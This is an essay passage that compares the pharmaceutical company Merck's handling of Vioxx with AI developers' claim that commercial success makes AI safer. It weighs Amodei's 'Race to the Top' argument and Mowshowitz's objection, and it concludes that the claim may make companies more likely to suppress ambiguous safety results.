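AI developers argue that their commercial success can make AI safer, whereas Merck never told doctors that patients would be safer if Vioxx outsold Celebrex. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best if Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

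The argument that commercial pressure can improve safety practices is partly plausible. Amodei says that recruits who chose Anthropic over other companies told those companies which of its practices had persuaded them, and that the companies then became more interested in the same practices. If customers and staff reward openness, companies have less reason to suppress safety signals. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

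On balance, the argument probably makes suppression more likely, because it turns a commercial interest into a moral one. A Merck scientist who worried about heart attacks could at least see that sales and safety conflicted. An AI researcher who believes the world is safer with their employer ahead of its competitors can see anything that slows the company, including an ambiguous test result, as a danger. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are evidence that the company sometimes resists commercial pressure, but not of how often the belief that it must stay ahead has decided a close call.
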